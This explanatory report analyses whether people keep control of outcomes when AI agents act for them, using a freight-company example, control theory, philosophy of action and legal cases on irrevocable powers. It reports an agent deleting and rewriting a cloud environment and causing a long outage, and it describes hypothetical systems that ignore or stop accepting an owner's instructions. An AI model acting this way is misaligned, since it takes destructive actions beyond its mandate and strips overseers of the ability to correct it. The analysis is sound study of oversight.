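# Who controls the outcome when people act through AI agents

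## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are AI systems that use tools and accounts to pursue a goal someone has given them, without asking for approval of each step. They place orders, write to suppliers, book transport and move money, and the person they act for often sees only the result. Whether that person still controls the result is partly a question about the technology, but economists, lawyers and philosophers have long asked the same question about many arrangements in which one party acts for another.

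Suppose the owner of a freight company gives an AI system authority to set rates, buy fuel and trucks, lease warehouses and invest the surplus, and tells it to keep the company solvent and make it grow. She reads a two-page summary once a month. By then the system has signed several hundred contracts, most of which she cannot undo. After three years, the company has left the regional routes she built it on and mostly carries refrigerated goods between two ports she has never visited. It makes money, and its leases run for a decade. Does she control where the company ends up?

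One can argue that she controls the outcome because she owns the company, chose the system, can switch it off, and gave an instruction that the system never went against, or that she doesn't because she chose none of this, heard of it late and can no longer change it. People who disagree about her may simply mean different things by "control".

The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large logistics company, describes hundreds of connected AI agents that handle pricing, orders and invoicing and secure truck capacity, but says they rely on the expertise of its human logisticians. Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026) reports that clients of Flexport, another freight firm, can let their own AI agents book shipments at a negotiated rate without opening Flexport's platform. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people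 in ChatGPT* describes assistants for private users that take on standing responsibilities, such as watching for a rise in the internet bill, or noticing that a television has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the user approves.

### Principals, agents and delegation

The owner in the example is the *principal*, the person or firm an agent acts for. "Agent" is more ambiguous because computer scientists and lawyers use it for different things.

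In computer science an agent is, roughly, something that acts. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reserves "AI agent" for systems with the technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, learning from feedback and doing all this without outside intervention, and they attribute a modest degree of agency to a robotic vacuum cleaner. An agent in this sense need not act *for* anyone, so a program that plays chess against itself qualifies.

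In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control. A lawyer who settles a client's case is one. Software is not, at least for now: the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as Kolt notes. So the freight company's system is an AI agent and not a legal agent. Sliding from one sense to the other does real damage here. The lawyer's agent acts under the principal's control by definition, and anyone who hears the system described as "the owner's agent" in that sense has half answered the question before asking it. (Economists have a looser usage again. They speak of principals and agents wherever one party delegates to another, and so count company directors as agents of the shareholders, which the Restatement does not.)

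*Delegation* means handing another the power to choose and carry out actions toward one's goal, so an owner who decides on a price and has software send it to the customer has not delegated pricing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation a little more simply, as the transfer of authority to execute tasks, but points out that AI agents work from vague instructions and so end up with more discretion over how they execute them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include the transfer of responsibility and accountability, as well as authority, in their definition. That is a reasonable aim for a well-designed system of delegation, but it doesn't suit this report as a definition, because whether responsibility follows authority to an AI system is one of the questions in dispute.

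It is easy to underestimate how much discretion a short instruction leaves. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user hasn't specified whether the agent may use any platform it chooses, how often it should report back, when it should ask for consent, or whether it can pass some of the work to other agents. The freight owner's instruction leaves even more open.

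Some of that openness is the purpose of delegating. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The passenger names the destination and gives up control over how the vehicle gets there, including lane changes and braking. Any principal gives up some control in this way. The freight owner needs to know whether she has also given up control over the destination.

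### Control of an outcome

Much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI never defines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and offer a definition. They count someone as being in control if that person can set goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals are "plausibly attainable" and would not have come about anyway. They define a goal as a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states.

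Someone controls an outcome if they can set a goal that is not bound to happen anyway and reliably bring it about, through their own acts or another's. A lottery winner wanted to win and did, but did not control the result because they could not have won reliably. Someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow will get it every time, but does not control the sunrise because it would have happened anyway. Under this definition, the person in control need not do the work themselves. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets goals for cost and punctuality and reaches them through trucks, schedules and drivers who each have their own goals.

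On this definition, control is relative to a goal, so there is no single answer to whether the freight owner is in control. She set the goal of staying solvent and growing, and freight companies fail often enough that success was not guaranteed. If she can rely on the system to achieve that goal, she controls whether her company survives, even though she could not explain a single lease. But she never set a goal about refrigerated cargo or the two ports. Chin and colleagues insist on always asking who is in control and at what level, and they allow that a person can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

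The company's solvency may not be enough to show that the owner had control, since "where the company ends up" surely covers more than that. But control is defined as an *ability*, so it also covers goals she could have set but didn't. Suppose she had wanted to keep the regional routes. If a line in her instruction would have kept them, she had control over that too and did not use it. If the line would have made no difference, or if she could only have known to write it after reading a summary that arrived too late, she had no control over them.

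Suppose the system would have pursued solvency and growth whatever she typed, because its developer had trained it to run any business that way. Her instruction would then have made no difference. She would have got exactly what she asked for, but she would have had no more control over it than over the sunrise. Chin and colleagues apply the condition to goals that come about through inaction. Applying it to goals that someone else's system would have delivered anyway extends it slightly, but the extension seems right. It implies that getting what she wanted is only weak evidence that a principal was in control.

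The definition leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, which its proposers acknowledge is a weakness. This does no harm for a machine with a target of 95% uptime. Reliability is harder to define for a company that goes through its next ten years only once. Judging it requires knowing how the company would have done had fuel prices or the owner's wishes been different, and a good result on the one path it took is little evidence of that. The proposers' four conditions for control are at least more definite things to check: the ability to reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with disturbances; and alignment between goals.

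One could also reject the question. Some social theorists, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it. On this view, the owner never controlled her company, even when she priced every load herself, so she has no control to lose. This is partly right, since events such as a fuel shortage limit what any owner can control. But it leaves no way to distinguish an owner who can steer her company, imperfectly, toward what she wants from one who cannot, and that is the difference she cares about.

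### Control over the AI system

People who worry about losing control to AI usually mean that nobody can constrain what the AI system does. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. The two can be very different, as in the freight company example.

The owner may have excellent control over her system and be able to switch it off instantly at any time. But after she does, the leases remain, the old customers have found other carriers, and the company is still committed to its two ports. Chin and colleagues give the everyday example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. Conversely, the owner might be unable to follow or correct the system while it runs and still reliably get the outcome she wanted, as the taxi passenger does.

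She can also lose control without the AI system or anyone else gaining it. If the AI agents of a dozen rival carriers reprice against one another all day, the company may end up with a result that neither she nor her system was aiming for. But the system could literally gain control. Chin and colleagues count anything whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed as a possible holder of control, whether or not it is conscious, so "the AI system controls the company" is a claim that could be true or false.

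### Who pays and who profits

People easily confuse control with liability. Suppose the system contracts to deliver a cargo of medicines, the cargo spoils, and the shipper sues. The software has no money and can't be sued, so the shipper's claim is against the company, and against the owner personally if she trades without limited liability. She may never have heard of the contract, so having to pay doesn't show that she was in control. The law can place a loss on someone for other reasons, such as that they chose to run the risk or can best afford to insure against it.

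Similarly, people can be morally responsible for outcomes they do not control. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings in a pattern that quietly cuts a student off from supervision. They say that such sustained delegation renounces control over the individual refusals. The head of the group still owes the student an answer because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, a duty to explain and justify that holds even without fault and is distinct from blame. The earlier opportunity did give her control over the agent's instructions, so the hard cases are those in which harm occurs even though the instructions were as good as anyone could have made them.

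Benefit is also different from control. If a strike closes a competing port and freight rates double, the owner grows rich because she owns the company, although she controlled neither the strike nor the rates. She could also have control without profit, for instance if she tells the system to keep serving her home town at a loss and it reliably does so. Confusing benefit with control is probably the more tempting mistake in practice, because an owner who sees good monthly summaries has little reason to ask who is in control, as she would if she were losing money.

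### Older delegations

Owners let managers run their companies long before software could do it. In the management writer Peter Drucker's model, as Baum and colleagues summarise it, a manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work, and assesses performance afterwards. So an owner who reads a monthly summary is following accepted management advice. Clients cannot judge much of what their lawyers do. Before the telegraph, a government that sent a general overseas might learn of a battle weeks after it ended. The Restatement acknowledges, in a passage Kolt quotes, that a principal's control is incomplete in practice because no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

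These cases were milder mostly because the principal could find out what the other person had understood. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't, and years of training and shared working life supply much of what goes unsaid. Baum and colleagues doubt that a principal can rely on either with an AI agent. The agent has no such working life behind it, and a conversation won't necessarily change its underlying dispositions. Baum and colleagues are perhaps a little generous to human subordinates, who sometimes agree and then carry on as before. Still, an owner has far more practice reading people than reading AI systems.

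The principal could also usually step back in. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) finds one stable premise across the economic and management literature on delegation: however imperfect the arrangement, the organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. The pace of human agents made stepping in easier. A human manager signs contracts at roughly the speed at which an owner could read them, while C.H. Robinson says one of its price quotes takes 32 seconds. The general is an exception, because he was out of reach and nobody could refight his battles, so "milder" describes managers and lawyers better than it describes him. But his government had long known him and what generals tend to want.

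In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered a machine that people can't effectively stop or correct while it runs, because it acts too fast to interrupt and its actions cannot be reversed. He advised its users to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really desired. With such a machine, the freight owner's control over the outcome would depend entirely on her opening instruction, which said only to keep the company solvent and make it grow.

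## What it takes to control an outcome through another's actions

When nobody can interrupt a machine, control over the outcome depends entirely on the opening instruction. The freight owner can still send her system a new instruction, ask it for longer reports, or switch it off. Whether these options give her control over the company's direction depends on what else she has. Chin and colleagues' four conditions are a good way to find out, because each can fail while the others hold.

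### The four conditions in the freight company

The first condition is that someone can set goals and replace them as circumstances change. Chin and colleagues imagine a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can change his route, book a later flight, or call off the trip if there is a storm at his destination. Each change protects something he cares about more than the plan he gives up. If he insists on the original route, he may lose the whole holiday.

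The freight owner can in principle do the same, since her system accepts new instructions. In practice, the owner of an AI system can lose this ability. She may have paid so much for a system built around one goal that she won't pay again to replace it, or the system may run somewhere out of her reach. Chin and colleagues also think an AI agent can reset goals on its own. They cite an agent called Kiro, which in December 2025 deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. But Kiro was probably pursuing a goal someone had given it, in a terrible way. None of these problems need apply to the freight owner, whose difficulty is that the tourist changes his route because he can see the traffic.

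Seeing the traffic is part of the second condition, which is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats for as long as the goal matters. The freight company has two such loops. In the inner loop, the AI system monitors freight rates and fuel prices, decides what to do, and signs contracts. In the outer loop, the owner monitors the system, decides whether she is satisfied with it, and instructs it. Chin and colleagues allow for both, since a loop can act on a subsystem as well as on the outside world. A delivery company, for example, sets its drivers' routes and bonuses and leaves the driving to them.

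The owner's outer loop works poorly because her information is late and lacks detail. Her two-page summary holds perhaps a thousand words, so if the system signs 300 contracts in a month, she gets about three words on each. She is like a driver without his glasses who can see other vehicles but not a child running into the road. Chin and colleagues illustrate the problem of late information with a political party that stops campaigning in a district because a poll put it well ahead, and still relies on that poll months later, after a scandal. Similarly, the March summary can show healthy revenue from the regional routes even though the system gave those customers notice on April 2.

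A longer summary might help the owner less than she hopes. Chin and colleagues take a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to imply that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to influence. To choose an intervention, the owner has to know roughly what it would do. She has such a model from years of pricing loads herself, but it becomes outdated once she stops.

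The third condition is capacity. Ashby's law, stated in 1956, is that a system needs a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances that could push it off course. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year. Delegation probably increases the company's capacity. If a port closes at midnight, the AI system can rebook hundreds of loads by morning, which the owner could not do by telephone.

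But delegation can erode the skills an owner would need to take the work back. Chin and colleagues report on three randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant until the experimenters removed it without warning. On fractions, these people then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. School arithmetic is very different from freight pricing, but the paper also cites a study of endoscopists, which found that doctors who used AI continuously became worse at detecting adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. The payments company Klarna gave two-thirds of its customer service chats to AI assistants and cut its staff, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna was able to find people to hire, but the freight owner may find that the people who knew the regional routes now work for a competitor.

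The last condition is that subordinate goals serve the higher ones. Two goals are aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it endangers the other. Many goals are neither, such as a delivery driver's wish to learn the guitar at weekends, which doesn't affect the company's goals. Unlike the other failures, misalignment doesn't require anything to break down. A driver with excellent eyesight and judgment, in a truck with good brakes, can still steal the truck and its load, in which case he, not the company, controls what happens to the goods.

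The freight owner's instruction can cause a milder version of this problem, because growing and staying solvent can conflict. A ten-year lease adds volume now but leaves the company exposed if traffic at the two ports falls in year six. The measure of success can also be flawed. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, and a driver who scans them there and then keeps them. Similarly, if the freight system measures growth by revenue, it may take on loads that make no profit. The owner could forbid it to sign leases longer than two years, but such rules usually narrow the range of responses, and the system then couldn't sign a longer lease even when that was the only way to keep a cold store.

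Now suppose that the owner stops reading even the monthly summary. Sensing in the outer loop fails first. Nothing else has to change that day. The system still accepts new goals, the inner loop still runs, and the system's goals are as well or badly aligned as before. The other losses follow more slowly. She can still change the goal, but she no longer learns when it needs changing. Misalignment that she would have corrected within a month goes on for years. Meanwhile, she and her staff gradually lose their skills.

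Solvency may never be in danger, because the inner loop maintains it. So she first loses control over everything she cared about but didn't write down. If the instruction was bad to begin with, alignment had already failed before she stopped reading the summaries, which were her best chance of finding out.

### Whether control has to be used

Suppose an owner keeps the outer loop working, reads everything for three years, likes what she sees and changes nothing. It isn't obvious whether she has controlled the company or only watched it do well.

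Chin and colleagues call control "an active state" that requires someone or something to act. This seems to count against her, but the "something" could be the system, and they also treat a decision to do nothing as a legitimate turn of the loop. The best-known argument that control need not involve intervention is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978).

Frankfurt asked what separates people's actions from things that merely happen in their bodies. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement serves a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it, so it isn't their action. As Carter recounts the argument, Frankfurt then considers a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and may never touch the controls. Frankfurt holds that he is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene.

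This seems right, since nobody thinks that drivers lose control of their cars on every straight stretch of road. The two sides are also closer in this example than they first appear, because the driver keeps watching the road and leaving the wheel alone. He completes the whole control loop even though he makes no correction. The same is true of an owner who reads everything without changing any of it.

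Low sun can blind a driver in a moment, as Chin and colleagues note. He can still turn the wheel whenever he likes, so in one sense he can still intervene. But he can't turn it when the road bends, and that ability made the coasting driver's case convincing. He can also brake to a halt, although he can't tell whether he is stopping on an empty road or on a level crossing. He therefore still controls whether the car keeps moving, but no longer controls where it goes.

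If the driver can see again but his brakes fail, he can still steer for a while. If the steering fails too, he can only watch. The most troubling case is one in which he doesn't know about the failure. The hill, the speed and his contentment are unchanged, but by Frankfurt's test he is no longer guiding the car, and he could find out only by pressing the pedal. Unused control is hard to tell from no control, so an owner who counts on an off switch she has never tried doesn't really know whether she has control.

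Frankfurt's driver is also ready to intervene, which a driver with good eyesight and working brakes might not be. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful heating system still leaves the room cold in a blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full strength. Similarly, an owner who would approve anything her AI system proposed has the power to refuse but will never use it, and it would be odd to say that this power gives her control of the company. If she would step in only to prevent a disaster, she controls little beyond whether disasters happen.

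Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher who has written on delegation, finds a conflict within Frankfurt's work. In 1969 Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, a man does something for his own reasons while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers, but never needs to intervene. Di Nucci argues that this example works only if action is not a matter of guidance. The person standing by has removed the man's power to do otherwise, so if acting requires that power, the man hasn't acted.

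A defender of Frankfurt might answer that guidance requires less than this. The man can still correct himself if he stumbles on the way to his goal, even though he can't change the goal. I find this answer plausible for bodily movements, but it doesn't help an owner much. The system is meant to correct stumbles, and she wants to know whether she could have had a different goal.

### Four owners

The accounts differ more clearly in the cases of four other freight owners. Each owner has handed a company to an AI system and wants the company to keep its regional routes.

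Ames gets the outcome he wants and could have changed it. He follows the business closely and the system would follow his corrections, though he has never needed to make any. Brandt also gets the outcome he wants but could not have changed it, because the developer trained the system to keep established customers and it ignores any instruction to drop them. Costa cannot understand the reports, but she has a switch that halts all new contracts. Dunne sees and understands every contract as the system signs it but cannot stop any of them, because she has lost the administrator's account and the system does not accept her instructions.

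On another account, control comes in degrees. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) lists five aspects of control over a thing: whether it tracks the person's wishes or instructions, whether the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, whether (and how precisely and how often) they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. On this account, a person has the most control possible when all five hold fully across a wide range of circumstances.

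| Owner | If control must be exercised | If it can be held in reserve | If it means setting goals and reliably reaching them | If it comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Only if choosing to leave things alone counts | Yes | Yes | High on all five aspects |
| Brandt | No | No | No, since the routes were safe anyway | The result tracks his wishes, but he can't alter it |
| Costa | Only when she uses the switch | Over whether the business goes on, not where it goes | Only for goals the system already serves reliably | Can stop, but can't understand or monitor |
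| Dunne | No | No | Only for goals the system already serves reliably | Understands and monitors, but can't intervene or stop |

Brandt looks exactly like Ames from the outside. Both have their routes and profits, and both are content. They differ in what would have happened if they had changed their minds, which no set of accounts would show.

Brandt's case is harder if his opening instruction did make the difference and the system then stopped taking instructions. Some notation from Chin and colleagues helps here. The function *f(g, s)* gives "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably bring it about. A person is in control *of a particular goal* if they have a system available for which the function gives "yes". To be in control without qualification, they must be able to set goals freely and have an adequate system for each goal they set.

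This second Brandt is in control of keeping the regional routes, but not of his company. If he changes his mind, he is stuck with a system that reliably delivers what he used to want. He had *control at launch*, meaning influence only through choosing the instructions and starting the process. He lacks *continuing control*, the ability to redirect, stop or undo the process while it runs.

Costa has more control over the company than Dunne, though many people would probably rather be Dunne, who at least knows what is going on. Costa's control is crude. Halting all new contracts at a freight company strands cargo and drives customers away. Like the blinded driver with his foot over the brake, she can't tell a good month from a bad one, so she has no better reason to use the switch today than tomorrow. The switch becomes useful only when someone else, such as the bank, gives her information.

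Dunne's knowledge gives her no control over the company. If she can sell her shares before the leases go bad, it gives her some control over her own finances, but the outcome she wanted was to keep the routes.

Nyholm doesn't propose adding up the five aspects of control, and doing so would be a mistake. By that measure, Dunne could easily come out ahead of Costa, and a football fan who understands the game, watches every minute and sees his team win would have more than half of what it takes to control the match. Understanding and monitoring improve an intervention, but they give a person no control if no intervention is possible.

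Nyholm also observes that different people may hold different aspects of control. If Costa and Dunne were partners, Dunne could watch the contracts and tell Costa when to use the switch, and together they would have much more control than either has alone. This would depend on Dunne reaching Costa in time and Costa believing her, and they could still only stop the company, not direct it. The original freight owner's position is close to Costa's, but once a month she also sees a small part of what Dunne sees.

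### Gaining control by giving it up

People often delegate because it gives them more control. Nyholm separates direct control from indirect control. A driver has direct control over a car's direction, and a passenger who can instruct a chauffeur has indirect control over it. Nobody can will themselves out of a bad mood, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest usually cheers them up can change their mood indirectly. He also says that control can be more or less robust, since a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather or when tired, conditions in which a poor driver may lose it.

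One reason to delegate is that indirect control can be more robust than direct control. A nervous driver in fog has direct control of the car but may lose it at the next bend. If a good chauffeur drove him instead, his control over getting home would be only indirect, but far more robust.

Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* is about this sort of exchange. As The Living Library describes the paradox, people fear that machines will take control, yet they often introduce new technology to increase their own control of a task. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand attribute the same point to him about autonomous technologies in particular. Chin and colleagues apply the idea to management, where an institution that wants its knowledge workers to solve a hard problem may have to let them choose how, and can lose control of the larger goal by restricting them needlessly.

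If the freight owner insisted on approving every quote, she would control each price, but she would lose the customers who won't wait and risk her control over whether the company survives. Nyholm borrows a more extreme example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car immediately obeys every spoken order. If a passenger says "stop" on a highway, the car stops in traffic, so the passenger has complete control of the car but much less control over whether they arrive alive.

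Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what the owner gives up. Chin and colleagues recall that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but sank because the iceberg ruptured five. Similarly, an owner might hand over pricing, fuel buying and routing and be better placed to get what she wants. Handing over the leases as well might make her lose control of the outcome, particularly if she can't take them back, and she may not realise this when she does it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, but that it leaves the difficult task of working out how far people can sustainably delegate to them.

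One could go further and deny that the owner has given up anything. Nyholm suggests that people who use AI systems may sometimes be acting *through* them, so that the system's goals are really the user's goals. Controlling the system would then be a form of self-control, for a company as much as for a person. This view is attractive when the system does pursue the owner's goals, but it assumes the alignment that is in doubt. By the same reasoning, a delivery company whose driver steals the goods would be acting through him, and the theft would count as the company's own act.

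Autonomous machines open "control gaps", as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), which sounds like a flat contradiction of Di Nucci. It isn't one, because the control they have in mind is the machine's own. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, say that an agent has a control gap when its actual causal control is less than the moral control that it ought to possess or, failing that, to mimic. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which they assume most machines can at best imitate. Their model case is a drunk driver, whose impaired judgment exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. (They propose the idea as a replacement for the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can be blamed.)

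A control gap is therefore a danger to others, which is separate from whether the owner controls the outcome. If the freight system schedules its drivers until they fall asleep at the wheel, it has a control gap, even if the owner asked for cheap haulage, got it, and could have intervened on any day. A system without a control gap might treat everyone safely and fairly and still take her company to two ports she never chose.

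The two problems do share a remedy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap. One is to make the machine a genuine moral agent, which nobody yet knows how to do. Another is to give its operators "meaningful human control", which requires them to understand how the machine works and how they can influence it. The other two reduce the risk. Engineers can build in barriers, such as a hard limit on financial exposure, and regulators can restrict where the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Of the four, only meaningful human control would help the freight owner to steer. A limit on exposure would cap her losses, but the system would still choose the ports.

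Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also distinguish a machine's operators, who contribute directly to its decisions, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. An autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. In 2024 they thought fully autonomous machines able to work well across many areas were rare, if they existed at all. The freight owner is nominally her system's operator, but she takes no part in its decisions between summaries. For most of the month, then, the system has no operator, even if its designers carefully provided for one.

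## Delegations that cannot be taken back

The freight owner's system has no operator between summaries, but she can become its operator again each month. Some delegations cannot be taken back, so the people who make them have control only at launch.

A will is a familiar example. Suppose the freight owner's grandfather left the company's first depot in trust for his family, on the condition that they never sell it. He could have revoked the will at any time while he was alive, but he can't now that he is dead. The family may keep the depot for forty years because of the condition he set, even if the town empties and he would have wanted to sell.

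In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes and sail past. He controls nothing while the song lasts, but the ropes keep him from drowning, so he hears the song and survives, as he intended.

Ulysses knew much more than the grandfather, who had to guess what would happen over decades. The enchantress Circe had told Ulysses what the danger was and what he would say when he met it, and the danger would pass within the hour.

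### When the opening instruction decides the result

Suppose the freight owner must choose between two mandates, A and B, and can never change her choice. If the company has a 0.9 probability of still serving its regional routes on some later date under A, and 0.1 under B, her choice largely decides whether the routes survive. If the probability is 0.5 under both, her choice has no effect on whether they survive, however long she deliberates, even though she has an even chance of getting the outcome she wants.

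To control X at launch, she needs one mandate that makes X likely and another that doesn't. If X has a probability of 0.9 under both mandates, she will probably keep the routes, but she has no control over whether she does, because her choice doesn't change the probability. If the probability is 0.2 under A and zero under B, her choice matters, but she can't reliably bring X about.

She also has to know which mandate is A and which is B. If she can't tell them apart and picks one at random, her chance of getting X is 0.5 (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1), the same as if the mandates made no difference. This is a real risk with an instruction like "stay solvent and grow", which sounds neutral about the regional routes but may turn out to be mandate B.

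The two figures get closer as the task gets longer. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance of an event that neither mandate covers, such as a new road toll or a rival's bankruptcy. Suppose also that after such an event the system is equally likely to keep the routes or drop them, whichever mandate it started with. The chance *s* that no such event happens in *n* months is 0.98ⁿ. The probability of X is then 0.9*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) under mandate A and 0.1*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) under mandate B, so the difference is 0.8*s*.

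| Time since launch | Chance of no uncovered event (*s*) | Probability of X under A | Probability of X under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 year | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.186 |
| 3 years | 0.483 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 10 years | 0.089 | 0.535 | 0.465 |

After ten years, her choice of mandate moves the probability by only about 0.07. If she could issue a new mandate every month based on what had happened, her choice would always move it by at least about 0.78. That is roughly what continuing control is worth in this example, provided she hears about each event and the system hasn't already done something irreversible.

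The 2% and the even chance afterwards are both invented. If the system's training inclines it toward large ports, both figures will drift toward, say, 0.2, and the developer will have had more influence over the routes than the owner.

Control at launch weakens over time only for matters that remain open. If mandate B leads the system to sell the regional depots in its first week, a new toll in year six won't bring them back, and the two figures stay far apart. A broader mandate can also help. "Keep serving the towns that depend on us" covers more unforeseen events than a list of routes does, but much depends on how the system interprets it.

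### Powers that the giver cannot revoke

A principal can usually dismiss an agent at any time, even after promising not to. But American courts have long enforced some powers over another person's legal position that are harder to revoke, as DeMott (2008) explains in *Irrevocable Proxies*. The lawyer Garrett Ham gives the example of John, who borrows $10,000 from Stacy and gives her the power to sell a piece of his property and repay herself from the proceeds. John can't revoke this power, because Stacy has a stake in the property itself. An estate agent who only hopes for a commission has no such stake, so John could dismiss her at any time.

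Stacy holds a *power given as security*. Like an agent, she can sign a sale that binds John. But she acts for her own benefit and John can't revoke the power, so she is not his agent under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006).

John's death may not end Stacy's power either. Under the Restatement's rules, which Laster (2022) quotes in *Hawkins v. Daniel*, a power given as security normally survives an attempt to revoke it and the giver's loss of mental capacity. It also survives the giver's death if the debt does. John can end the power himself only by repaying the loan. It also ends if a sale becomes illegal or impossible, or if Stacy surrenders it.

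Laster, a Delaware judge, was deciding a case in which the owners had no such means. In 1997 Joseph Pike had to give up control of a venture he had founded to sell the abortion drug RU-486 in the United States. He gave three men an irrevocable proxy, the power to vote his shares in the company that ran the venture. A partnership bought 75% of the company's shares and accepted the proxy along with them. Sharon Hawkins came to hold 88% of the investors' interests in that partnership. By 2001 the trouble with Pike was over, and her husband Gregory, who made the decisions about her investment, asked to end the proxy. Bradley Daniel, one of the three proxy holders, replied that it was irrevocable.

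The bids for the shares give a rough idea of what the votes were worth. In 2021, according to Delaware Courts, Gregory Hawkins proposed paying between $12 million and $15 million for the shares if they came free of the proxy. Another bidder, who assumed the proxy would stay, valued everything the partnership owned at about $6.1 million, though he was one of the proxy holders and so not a neutral appraiser. Sharon Hawkins had most of the partnership's economic interest in the shares but no say in how anyone voted them.

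Laster reasoned that an owner who makes a proxy irrevocable gives up the oversight that comes with being able to end it. Delaware judges therefore interpret such proxies strictly and resolve any ambiguity against the holder. The partnership could not end this proxy while it owned the shares, but Laster held that the proxy would lapse if the partnership sold them to an unrelated buyer. The state's Supreme Court agreed in January 2023.

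A bank might want something similar from the freight owner. Suppose it lends her money on condition that the AI system manages the company's cash until she repays, and that only the bank can change the system's instructions. The bank would hold the legal power, because software cannot hold one. The owner would have control at launch, when she signs, and the bank would have continuing control. She might still be right to sign, since the bank wouldn't lend otherwise.

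### Code that nobody can switch off

Stacy can at least decide not to sell, but nobody could call off the process at issue in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash. Willett (2024) wrote the opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court.

Tornado Cash ran on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. In 2019, its developers uploaded a set of "smart contracts", programs that run automatically when someone sends them money or a command. A user could pay 100 units of the currency Ether into a pool, receive a secret key, and later use the key to withdraw the same amount to a different address. If enough people used the pool, an outsider couldn't tell which deposit a withdrawal came from.

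At first the developers could change the pool programs. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty of the programs could never be changed again. They later set up an organisation whose members could vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen currency. In 2022 the US Treasury put the service on its sanctions list, and six users sued. The Treasury relied on a statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the users in November 2024 because it found that the service's programs that can't be changed are nobody's property.

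Willett argued that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some power over the thing, typically including the power to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even under the sanctions the hackers could withdraw their money. The lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, and the developers could do none of these things to the programs. He also denied that the programs were contracts, because nobody remained on the other side to make an agreement or withdraw from one.

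The argument is convincing that the developers lacked continuing control. But the court was interpreting a sanctions statute, and owning a program is different from controlling its results. At launch, the developers had strong control over how the pools worked. They wrote the program so that whoever presents the right key gets the money, whether in 2020 or in 2040. They had much less control over who would use the pools. They could have built a service that screened its users, or built nothing, so their choice made laundering through these pools possible, but it did not determine whether North Korean hackers or a donor to Ukraine would use them.

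The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The law firm Reed Smith noted in *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* that the ruling had left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, even though the developers had given up control of the pools. The jury reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

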